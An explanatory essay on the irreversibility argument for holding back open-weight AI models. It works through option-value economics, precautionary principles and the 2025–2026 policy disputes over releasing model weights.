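# The irreversibility argument against spreading powerful AI tools

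## The argument and the kinds of release it concerns

The irreversibility argument is a case for holding back a powerful AI model while its dangers are still uncertain. It applies when a developer has finished training a model and early tests suggest that it could help someone break into computer networks or work with dangerous pathogens. Nobody can yet tell how much it would help, or how well defenders would cope. The developer can publish the model or hold it back, and a government may be able to overrule that decision. Supporters argue that a developer who holds a model back by mistake can still publish it a few months later, but nobody can recall the copies once it is published. They conclude that a decision-maker who is unsure should hold back first.

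The argument rests on the irreversibility asymmetry, the claim that release is permanent while a restriction can be lifted later. The dispute over this claim is mostly about open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. A developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. The usual alternative is hosted access, in which people use the model on the developer's servers.

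### The range of access

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed", and the choices differ in what the developer still controls after release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, has a similar scale with a separate step for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples).

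| Form of access | What people outside the company get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Change, retrain or delete the model |
| Selected partners | Use of the model by a chosen group | Pick the members, watch how they use it, stop before going wider |
| Hosted access | Use through a website or API | Monitor, filter, correct, suspend accounts, withdraw the model |
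| Hosted access with fine-tuning | The same, plus some power to adapt the model | The same, though customers' training can weaken the safeguards |
| Open weights | Their own copy, to run and modify | Ask download sites to remove the files, offer a newer version |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | The same as for open weights |

Hosted access gives a developer many ways to intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for treating advanced AI as a matter of national security, lists identity checks on customers, filters on requests and answers, mechanisms that interrupt a model when it starts to process weapons-related material, and continuous monitoring of how people behave. A provider that finds a flaw can also correct it for every user at once. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues,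 2024) cautions that developers of closed models can restrict or block malicious users "in theory", though in practice they have to notice the misuse first.

Developers lose most of these powers when they release open weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which deters casual users. But the developer cannot revoke copies that people already hold, see what they do on their own machines, or make them install a corrected version. Licence terms still formally apply, but Kapoor and colleagues judge them hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also places the start of an "irreversibility dilemma" at this point on the scale, where users first download the weights. Publishing the training data and code as well may matter a good deal to researchers, but it has little effect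 on whether the developer can recall the model.

A developer can also widen access in steps, with a chance to stop between them, which is called staged release. In a defender-first window, selected defenders get a model before everyone else does. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to a handful of partners under the name Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak. The developers used to choose the members. In July 2026, according to a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House began to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models, although an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

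Restricting a model in this debate therefore usually means letting people use it only on the developer's servers and terms, rather than barring everyone from using it. Users can't keep their data entirely to themselves, adapt the model freely, or keep using a version that the provider wants to retire. The developer keeps its control only as long as the weights stay secret, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards, just as anyone who downloads openly released weights can. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

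### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A released capability cannot be recalled.
2. A restriction can later be relaxed at tolerable cost.
3. Decision-makers are uncertain now and will know more later.
4. Under such uncertainty, they should prefer the choice that keeps the other open.

Conclusion: they should restrict for now.

Premises 1 and 2 together make up the irreversibility asymmetry, and each contains a word that means more than it first appears to. Premise 1 is about a *capability*, whereas the fact that downloads can't be recalled applies to a particular set of weights. If users can get much the same capability from a substitute, meaning another model or tool, withholding the weights withholds little. Premise 2 requires the burden of relaxing a restriction to be *tolerable*, and that burden includes both the effort of lifting the restriction and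 whatever people lost while it was in place.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares release policies mathematically by adding up each policy's benefits and harms over time, then subtracting a one-time loss for whatever nobody can undo. The baseline represents the irreversibility asymmetry by making this loss positive for open weights, because nobody can recall copied parameters, and zero for controlled access. Commey treats the zero as an assumption and varies it in later runs, since a break-in at the provider, political capture, or a failure that hits many services at once could also cause permanent losses under controlled access.

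The argument needs both halves of Premise 3. If decision-makers were already sure of the dangers, they could act on what they know. If they were unsure but had no prospect of finding out more, waiting would only delay the decision. Premise 4 supplies the rule for choosing. It rests on what economists call option value, the extra value of a choice that leaves one free to act on what one learns later. The rule gives a reason to wait, but large enough drawbacks to waiting can outweigh it.

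The conclusion is provisional, and some of its defenders say what should end the restriction. The essay *Thoughts on open source AI*, for example, rejects a permanent ban. It describes a hypothetical 2100 in which people are settling Mars with the help of a safe superintelligence and have little reason to fear the weights of GPT-5. Under its proposal, a developer must first identify and disclose the threats a system would enable, and society must put measures in place against them. The developer is then free to publish the system.

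OpenAI went through most of these steps in the summer of 2025. It had planned to publish an open-weight model in July, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. OpenAI said that versions its staff had deliberately fine-tuned for harmful uses did not reach the company's threshold for high capability.

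The episode fits the four premises well, but it is an easy case for the second. A company that lifts its own hold, with a launch already prepared, faces none of the obstacles that a legislature faces in repealing a law. It is also unclear whether the tests alone led to the approval. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) attributes it partly to gpt-oss being weaker than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

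### Two arguments that resemble it

People often confuse the irreversibility argument with a simpler one, that a release would do more harm than good in expectation. The simpler argument weights each possible outcome by its present probability and adds up the results. For example, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. It also says that open weights could reduce the larger risk of an AI takeover by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. Neither the harm nor the benefit in this comparison depends on learning more later.

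The irreversibility argument is distinct from the argument that a release would do more harm than good. Suppose a developer could delete every copy of a published model by pressing a button. The irreversibility argument would lose its first premise, but the deaths that might occur before anyone pressed the button would still count against release. Conversely, someone who expects a release to do more good than harm may still have reason to wait if a few months of testing could change that view.

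The irreversibility argument also differs from the rule that one should always guard against the worst case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguished the two in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst scenario. Sunstein gives two grounds for the second principle: people tend to underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. A worst-case rule can justify a restriction even when there is no prospect of learning more, and that restriction has no natural end, because a sufficiently bad scenario remains conceivable after any number of tests. The irreversibility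 argument weakens as the uncertainty shrinks, and it can apply to harms well short of catastrophe.

The word "irreversible" is confusing because it has several meanings. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) starts from the point that time runs one way, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. Environmental economists use the word for a loss of flexibility, while environmental ethicists use it for harms that they regard as different in kind from others. The four premises rely on the economists' meaning. A death that someone causes with a hosted model is as final as one caused with a downloaded copy, but the provider can shut off the hosted model before someone uses it to cause another.

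### Who accepts the premises, and how far they go

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 as a statement about weights, even among people who favour publishing them. Kapoor and colleagues write that "open release of model weights is irreversible", but they also describe how open models benefit competition, science and transparency. They focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and called for better research because they found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk for most of them.

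Hendrycks and colleagues use stronger language but still stop short of a general rule. They compare published weights to a published recipe for a biological weapon, which anyone can exploit indefinitely. They also point out that people may improve a model after its release, making it more dangerous than earlier tests suggested. This makes the first premise matter more, because the developer could no longer act on that discovery. Yet they ask for case-by-case cost-benefit analysis rather than an ideological commitment to openness. They make an exception for the most dangerous models, calling it irresponsible to publish the weights of models that can create weapons of mass destruction and proposing an international agreement against releasing models with the skill of an expert virologist. They do not expect such limits to hold forever, but intend them to give governments time to make society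 more resilient.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prompted a public debate between these positions in July 2026. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. On 20 July the news site Axios reported that US officials had looked at ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings among the options. The year before, the Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would cut off American access to their technology without a licence.

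The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories grant that published weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they deny that prohibition is the right response. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that a handful of closed models would create single points of failure. They also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. These arguments directly challenge the idea that a restriction does little harm while it lasts. Because the letter is aimed at prohibition, it is less clear how far they apply to a short hold on one unusually dangerous model.

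Anthropic did not sign, which led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Many of the signatories also had a commercial interest, since they sell chips, cloud services or products that gain from cheap open models. On 27 July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that weights "cannot be withdrawn" once released and that their use is very difficult to monitor. He nevertheless rejected a ban on American businesses using them, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

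As Amodei's objection shows, the irreversibility argument applies to the decision to publish a model. A later rule about who may *use* the model preserves no option, because the copies are already out. The July quarrel tended to blur this distinction. Amodei asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. (He also wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.) A compulsory test is in effect a temporary hold, and its rationale is close to premise 3. Amodei writes that whether open models add risk should be settled by testing, not decided in advance. He doubts the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders, especially in biology, where an attacker might move quickly and a defence could take years. In the statement, he does not specify what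 should happen to a model that fails.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, took a position between the two camps in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), though he places himself firmly on the side of open weights. He calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, because releasing a model that made catastrophe much easier could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. But he argues that a government should block publication only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than merely move access to another country or channel. By catastrophic he means mass-casualty or comparably systemic harm. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model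 had reached that threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

Buytaert's test reverses premise 4. Under the irreversibility argument, a decision-maker should hold back while clear evidence is missing, whereas Buytaert would publish. The disagreement is over who must produce the evidence when neither side has it, and accepting that weights are irretrievable does not settle that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tiered release, takes the position furthest from Buytaert's. It would require developers to meet concrete safety criteria and would rule out publishing a model at all if it cannot be released safely.

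The US government has so far not banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in mid-October that it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November, according to a Reuters story republished as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials were considering a milder step that would require companies such as Airbnb, which runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen model, to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

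Critics of the irreversibility argument have three main replies. The first is that restriction also does lasting harm, including to defenders who have no other way to get a comparable model. The second is that restriction concentrates offensive capability among those allowed access, a concern that *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) raised early in the debate. The third is that the laws, agencies and surveillance that enforce a restriction may be hard to undo, even after the reason for the restriction has gone.

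## Why a choice that keeps options open can be worth more

Premise 4, the rule that someone who is unsure should prefer the choice that keeps the other open, comes from conservation economists who asked when a planner should develop land that could not be restored. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry looked at a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

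They found the same mistake in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An analyst who doesn't know what a forest will be worth usually replaces the unknown value with its average, or expected value, and approves the project if expected benefits exceed expected costs. This method ignores the fact that a planner who leaves the forest standing can learn more and still fell it next year, an option that felling it now removes. Henry proved that planners who work from averages take irreversible steps more often than they should. Arrow and Fisher, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, wrote that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be "adjusted to reflect the loss ...". They called this adjustment quasi-option value.

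The result holds even for a risk-neutral person, who is indifferent between a certain gain of 4 and a gamble that pays 4 on average. This person still has a reason to wait, because using the new information raises the average. The argument therefore does not require people to accept a worse average in return for safety, as the maxim "better safe than sorry" does.

### An example with two periods

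Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to publish the weights. There are two periods, which count equally. In each period, society gains 10 if a benign model is in circulation and loses 30 if a dangerous one is. The chance that this model is dangerous is 0.2, and tests will have shown whether it is by the start of the second period.

Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period on average, or 4 over the two periods. Never publishing is worth 0, so an analyst who compared only these two choices would recommend publishing. A developer who waits gets nothing in the first period, then publishes only if the model is benign, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

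| Policy | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, permanently | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Publish now, withdraw the model if it is dangerous | +2 | +8 | +10 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as publishing now. The developer gives up an average benefit of 2 in the first period and avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6 in the second.

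*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a short general proof, which the same numbers illustrate. A developer who will know the truth before choosing can take the better action in each case, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A developer who will not know it has to choose one action for both cases, and the better action averages 2. The first average can never be lower than the second, because a developer with information can ignore it. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. After a permanent release, nothing is left to choose in the second period, so the information has no value. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of waiting but not of publishing.

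The prospect of learning more makes an immediate, irreversible step less attractive, but that step may still be the best one. If *p* is the chance of danger, publishing now is worth 20 − 80*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/7, or about 14%. An analyst who ignored learning would recommend publishing until *p* reached 25%, so the option argument changes the decision only between 14% and 25%. Below 14% the developer should publish at once, and above 25% publishing now has a negative expected value even if learning is ignored. The argument can't settle a disagreement between someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 50%, because they would disagree about publishing now even if nobody expected to learn anything.

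### Why all three conditions are needed

The case for waiting in the example holds only if the step is irreversible, its payoff is uncertain, and the decision-maker may learn more about that payoff by waiting.

Suppose first that the developer could withdraw the model. Publishing now would be worth 10, because the developer would get the average benefit of 2 in the first period and then keep the model available only if it were benign. Waiting would still be worth 8. A company that offers hosted access is in roughly this position, because it can shut the model down. The same model, with the same doubts about it, can therefore be ready for hosted access but not for open weights.

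Without learning, waiting is worth only 2, because the developer would face the same gamble a period later, with one period fewer in which to benefit. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, likewise states that there is "nothing to be gained by delay" when nobody can resolve the ignorance. Without uncertainty, a developer who knew the model was benign would gain 20 by publishing now and 10 by publishing later, and one who knew it was dangerous would never publish.

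What the developer learns must also be able to change its decision. If the worse kind of model were worth +1 a period instead of −30, the developer would publish whatever the test results were, so waiting for them would only waste a period.

Fisher and Hanemann also stress that their model assumes people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone develops the land. They think this is reasonable for wild species, because biologists find out what a plant is good for by studying it, and would learn nothing from ploughing up its habitat. But Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the result may fail if some development yields information that waiting cannot. This is a serious possibility for a new technology, and economic models of AI adoption depend heavily on it. If people can discover a model's harms only by using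 it, they learn nothing about those harms while it is held back. They would learn something from a full and permanent release, but too late for the developer to act on it. The useful step would be a limited release, which is neither full publication nor waiting.

The argument is harder to apply to partial release, because the 1974 proofs cover a narrower class of decisions. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the result for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the scale of the project. Later economists, starting with Larry Epstein in 1980, studied decisions about how much to invest and concluded that better information could sometimes justify a larger irreversible commitment at the start. Narain and colleagues reply that these economists mistook sufficient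 conditions for necessary ones, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one such exception, which occurs when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Publishing weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the original proofs fit it well, but they offer less guidance on how many customers to admit to a hosted service.

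### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which come to 6 and 4 in the example. The first, quasi-option value, comes from environmental economics, and the second comes from the study of business investment. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the observation that firms can't recover most of what they invest but can often delay investing until they know more about prices and costs. Such an opportunity resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later without having to, so economists call this approach "real options".

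Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* how the two measures differ. Quasi-option value is the value of expected learning, given that the decision-maker postpones the irreversible step. In the example, waiting is worth 8 with learning and 2 without it, so the quasi-option value is 6.

If the developer can either publish now or wait and learn, the better choice is worth 8. If the developer must publish now or never, the better choice is worth 4. The real-options value is the difference, 8 − 4 = 4, which is what the freedom to postpone and learn is worth. This figure is smaller because it subtracts what the developer could have had by publishing now.

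The two measures lead to the same decision if one applies each with its own rule. If the real-options value is positive, the developer should wait. The rule for quasi-option value also requires what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even if one learns nothing. In the example, the quasi-option value is 6 and the simple option value is 2 − 0 = 2. The developer should wait because their sum, 8, exceeds the net value of publishing now, which is 4. The 8 already includes the value of learning, so adding the 6 to it would count the learning twice.

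Publishing now can be the better choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. Suppose the chance of danger were 0.1 instead of 0.2. Waiting would then be worth 9 with learning and 6 without it, so the quasi-option value would be 3. But publishing now would be worth 12, so the developer should publish, and the real-options value would be zero.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss waiting because quasi-option value looks small. Traeger describes a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing with equal probability, so its net value today is 1. Its quasi-option value is at most 0.5, but postponing is still better if a unit of benefit next period is worth more than two-thirds of a unit today. The rest of the value of waiting comes from being able to carry out the project later.

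Fisher and Hanemann estimated quasi-option value, which they call option value, for a real piece of land. In a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico, botanists had found a wild perennial relative of maize that resists several major diseases of the crop. Breeders might be able to turn it into a cheaper source of corn, or might get nothing from it. Using a simplified model of the American corn market and partly hypothetical probabilities, Fisher and Hanemann put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.11 billion, those of preserving it at $0.76 billion, and the option value at $328 million. A planner should therefore develop the land only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn more would develop it for any positive difference.

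Here the adjustment is about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development, so it could decide only a close case. Its size for a given AI model depends on how much tests could reveal and how much harm they could prevent, which the theory does not specify.

### When waiting loses its lead

The example so far favors waiting. It assumes that the developer always learns the truth, always lifts the hold when the results are good, and has no competitors, so waiting loses only the first period's benefit. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on how people use such reasoning, objects to treating options as if they kept their full value over time. Delay often reduces the benefits of an action, and sometimes it means missing the chance to act altogether.

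Waiting leads by 8 to 4. Each row below changes one assumption and shows when the lead disappears.

| Change to the example | Value of waiting | Equal to publishing now when |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting causes a further, permanent loss of *c* | 8 − *c* | *c* = 4 |
| The restriction has a chance *r* of never being lifted | 8 × (1 − *r*) | *r* = 1/2 |
| The developer has only a chance *q* of learning the truth | 2 + 6*q* | *q* = 1/3 |
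| Someone else has a chance *s* of releasing the same thing in period two | 8 − 6*s* | *s* = 2/3 |

The permanent loss is in addition to the benefit of 2 that the developer gives up in the first period. It covers harm that remains after the restriction ends, such as the damage from an attack that a defender could have stopped with the model. A loss of 4 equals the total benefit of an immediate release over both periods, so in this example waiting can still be the better choice even if it causes a fair amount of lasting harm. We would need evidence to know how large such losses are in practice.

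If the restriction is never lifted, the developer gets nothing in either period, even when the model is benign. The value of waiting therefore falls in proportion to the chance that this happens, so a chance of 1/2 halves it. The calculation is the same whether a legislature never repeals the law or a company decides to keep the model to itself.

A developer who has learned nothing by the second period must decide using the original odds. Publishing is then worth 2 on average, which is better than never publishing, so the developer publishes. With a chance *q* of learning, waiting is worth 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 6*q*. If *q* is below 1/3, publishing at once is better. A promise to "study the matter further" is therefore a weak reason to wait unless the study is reasonably likely to give an answer before the hold ends.

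The last row supposes that someone else publishes an identical model at the start of the second period, regardless of the test results. The world then gets the model whether it is benign or dangerous, and the second period is worth 2 instead of 8. The break-even chance is 2/3, the highest tolerance in the table. Competition is therefore not a complete answer to the argument, because holding back keeps most of its value if a rival is merely possible.

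The timing of the rival's release also affects the result. If the rival were certain to publish at the start of the first period, the total would be 4 whether or not the developer held back. If the rival were certain to publish one period later, holding back would lower the total to 2, because people would go without the model in the first period and still be exposed to its dangers in the second.

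Each of these break-even points assumes that the other problems are absent, but real decisions usually involve several at once. Suppose waiting causes a permanent loss of 1, the restriction has a 1/5 chance of never being lifted, the developer has a 3/4 chance of learning the truth, and there is a 1/5 chance that someone else publishes in period two. Waiting would be worth at least 6.4 with any one of these problems alone, but with all four it is worth about 3.6, less than the 4 from publishing now.

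The thresholds also depend on the chance of danger. If that chance were 0.15 instead of 0.2, publishing now would be worth 8 and waiting 8.5. A 1 in 17 chance that the restriction was never lifted would then be enough to erase the advantage of waiting. Near the edge of the range where the argument works, small flaws in the restriction can therefore make waiting the worse choice.

### Irreversible harms on both sides

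Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, from *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies this theory to regulation. It says regulators should accept some burden, financial or otherwise, to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later. If the harm turns out to be slight, they don't use the option. In his later essay on environmental harm, Sunstein adds that the right amount of burden depends on the details and that it may fall on the people least able to bear it.

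Keeping options open sometimes requires costly action. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider an authority deciding whether to build a treatment plant to stop the pollution of a lake. If it builds the plant and then learns that the lake was never in danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the trout die out, another species may take their place, and the trout may never return even in clean water. Inaction is the irreversible step here. The option argument therefore does not favour the status quo as such, and it supports holding back a model only to the extent that holding back is the reversible step.

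The loss in the example is a loss of flexibility, which is what economists mean by "irreversible". Ethicists mean the loss of something unique, which Sunstein illustrates with the extinction of a species of tiger. People who mourn the tigers mean that nothing else can take their place, not only that replacing them would be expensive. Sunstein notes that this does not make the species infinitely valuable, since even people who love tigers will pay only so much to save them. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both senses to public health and medicine.

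The value of lost flexibility can be calculated, but the loss of something unique justifies only a demand that decision-makers recognise what they are giving up. Permanence alone justifies neither the calculation nor the demand. Sunstein remarks that losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, yet nobody proposes a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. Similarly, a developer who publishes a harmless model permanently gives up control over it, but that control was never needed.

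Sunstein also warns that every option can cause irreversible harm, in which case regulators face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Limits on fossil fuels may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks, and companies cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions. He cites an American case about a logging road. Courts at the time tended to presume that they should halt projects that threatened the environment, but applying that presumption automatically here would have kept foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests.

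In 1996, Charles Kolstad studied the 1974 result under these conditions and pointed out that a decision about a long-lived pollutant involves two kinds of irreversibility. The pollutant stays in the environment, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but the money spent on equipment to cut them can't be recovered, which favors waiting until the need is certain.

Saphores and Carr built a model to see which consideration prevails. In it, a planner watches the stock of a pollutant fluctuate at random and can make one permanent cut in emissions, at an unrecoverable cost. They worked out how high the stock should be before the planner acts. A little randomness can raise or lower this threshold, depending partly on how the cost of the cut compares with the damage it prevents. With enough randomness, the planner should act at once, because the expected damage grows with the uncertainty while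 the cost of the cut stays the same. They contrast this with an earlier model by Pindyck, in which the uncertainty is about how heavily society will value the damage, and more uncertainty is a reason to delay. Uncertainty and irreversibility alone therefore don't determine whether a planner should hurry or wait.

A formula in Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper helps explain why. The adjustment that learning makes to a decision is the value of the information to someone who has taken one course minus its value to someone who has taken the other. In the original example, the information is worth 6 to a developer who has waited and nothing to one who has published, so the adjustment is 6 in favour of waiting. If the developer can withdraw a published model, the information is also worth 6 after publication, because it lets the developer avoid a dangerous second period. The adjustment is then zero,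 which leaves only the average benefit of 2 from publishing in the first period, so publishing is the better choice.

For the intermediate cases, let *r* again be the chance that the restriction is never lifted, and let *w* be the chance that the developer can withdraw a published model. The adjustment in favour of waiting is 6(1 − *r*) − 6*w*. It is positive only if a restriction is more likely to be lifted after good results than a release is to be withdrawn after bad ones. A general presumption for caution would require this to be true of every restriction and every release, which does not follow from the theory.

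A positive adjustment must still outweigh the benefits that people lose by waiting. In the example, waiting is better only if 8(1 − *r*) exceeds 4 + 6*w*. If the developer has no chance of withdrawing the model (*w* = 0), waiting is better only if the chance of the restriction becoming permanent (*r*) is below 1/2. If the developer has a 1/3 chance of withdrawing it, that limit falls to 1/4. If a restriction and a release are both certain to be permanent, neither choice keeps the other open, and publishing is better because it is worth 4 and restricting is worth 0.

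The calculation above assumes that whoever holds the option will use it well. Sometimes people are better off without flexibility, as Ulysses was when he had himself tied to the mast. Sunstein calls this benefit precommitment value. Regulators may want to bind themselves to guard against lobbying, short-sightedness or weakness of will. Similarly, a developer who keeps the option to publish could give in to investors who want publication before the tests are finished.

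### How the rule differs from maximin

People sometimes confuse the option argument with a worst-case rule, the strict form of which is called maximin. Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of publishing now is −60, which occurs if the model is dangerous and circulates for both periods, while the worst outcome of waiting for the truth is 0. Waiting is therefore the better choice under both rules here, but with different numbers the two rules can lead to different choices.

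The probability of danger does not affect the choice under maximin. If it were one in a million, publishing now would be worth almost 20 on average and waiting almost 10, so a developer who followed the option argument would publish. A developer who followed maximin would still wait, because publishing could still lead to −60. Being able to withdraw the model would not change the maximin choice either. At the original probability of danger, publishing would then be worth 10 on average against 8 for waiting, but its worst outcome would be −30, which is still below the worst outcome of waiting, 0.

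Maximin also does not count the benefits that make a temporary hold better than a permanent one. Waiting and never publishing both have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally, even though waiting has an average value of 8, compared with 0 for never publishing.

Maximin does not reliably favor restriction either. Suppose there were a remote chance that defenders without the model would suffer an attack causing a loss of 100. The worst outcome of waiting would then be lower than −60, and maximin would recommend publishing at once, again regardless of how unlikely the attack was. Sunstein's warning about harms on all sides applies especially to maximin, because anyone who can imagine a worse disaster on the other side can reverse its recommendation.

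Maximin is easiest to defend when nobody can put a probability on the dangers. The example assumed a probability of 0.2. A developer does not need an exact figure, because waiting for the tests is the better choice in the original example at any value above 1/7. But experts may be unable to say even whether the probability is above such a threshold. The expected-value version of the argument then cannot settle the choice, and someone who still wants to restrict the model needs a separate reason for guarding against the worst case.

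## What a release makes permanent, and what it does not

Nobody can recall downloaded files, but premise 1 is a broader claim about capability. Publishing weights affects how many copies exist, what the developer can do about them, who has the capability, and what harm people do with it. Only some of these effects are permanent, and some would have happened without the release.

### Copies, powers, capability and harm

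Copies are the clearest example of what a release makes permanent. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can keep sharing a file over peer-to-peer networks after download sites remove it. Even a limited release can spread this way. To show how hard such limits are to enforce, they cite LLaMA 1, which Meta offered only to approved researchers in March 2023.

A developer that releases copies of a model gives up its control over them, including the power to keep the safeguards in place. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that tests done before release therefore cover only the model the developer published. Nobody is required to test the altered versions other people make from it.

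Developers can sometimes keep some control over a model after releasing it. Many people who use an open model rent it from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. These companies know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. This is more practical for the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so a casual user needs a host. But developers can't rely on this monitoring, because a determined attacker can rent servers to run the model or find a host that doesn't check what its customers do.

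Some users want this permanence. A hospital or laboratory that builds on an open model knows that the provider can't change or retire it, and researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later.

The capability can spread even if nobody copies the weights. Other laboratories may reach the same level on their own or by distilling a hosted model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. If he is right, some of the capability Anthropic kept on its own servers is already in weights that anyone can download.

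Theft of a model's weights falls between publication and hosted access. The developer loses control of the stolen copy but can still monitor and correct the service it runs for everyone else. The capability may not spread much further, because a thief who wants an advantage has a reason to keep the weights private. But the developer may not know about the theft, and it cannot control whether the thief later publishes the weights.

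| | Weights published | Weights stolen | Hosted access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Anyone can hold one, and nobody can count them | The thief holds at least one | The developer and its cloud providers hold them |
| Developer's powers | Lost over every downloaded copy | Lost over the stolen copy, kept over the hosted service | Kept |
| Spread of the capability | Immediate, to anyone with the hardware or a willing host | Limited to the thief, unless the thief shares it | Slower, through distillation and rivals' own work |
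| Harm already done | As lasting as the harm itself | The same | The same |

A provider can end hosted access within hours, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 on the US government's orders. That stops further use of those models, but customers keep what they learned or built with them.

### Permanence and substitutes

The permanence of a release matters little if an attacker can get an equally useful model elsewhere, which is why Kapoor and colleagues focus on marginal risk. The NTIA, a US government agency, took a similar position in 2024. As Toh and Jain recount, it found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and to act if they became more capable.

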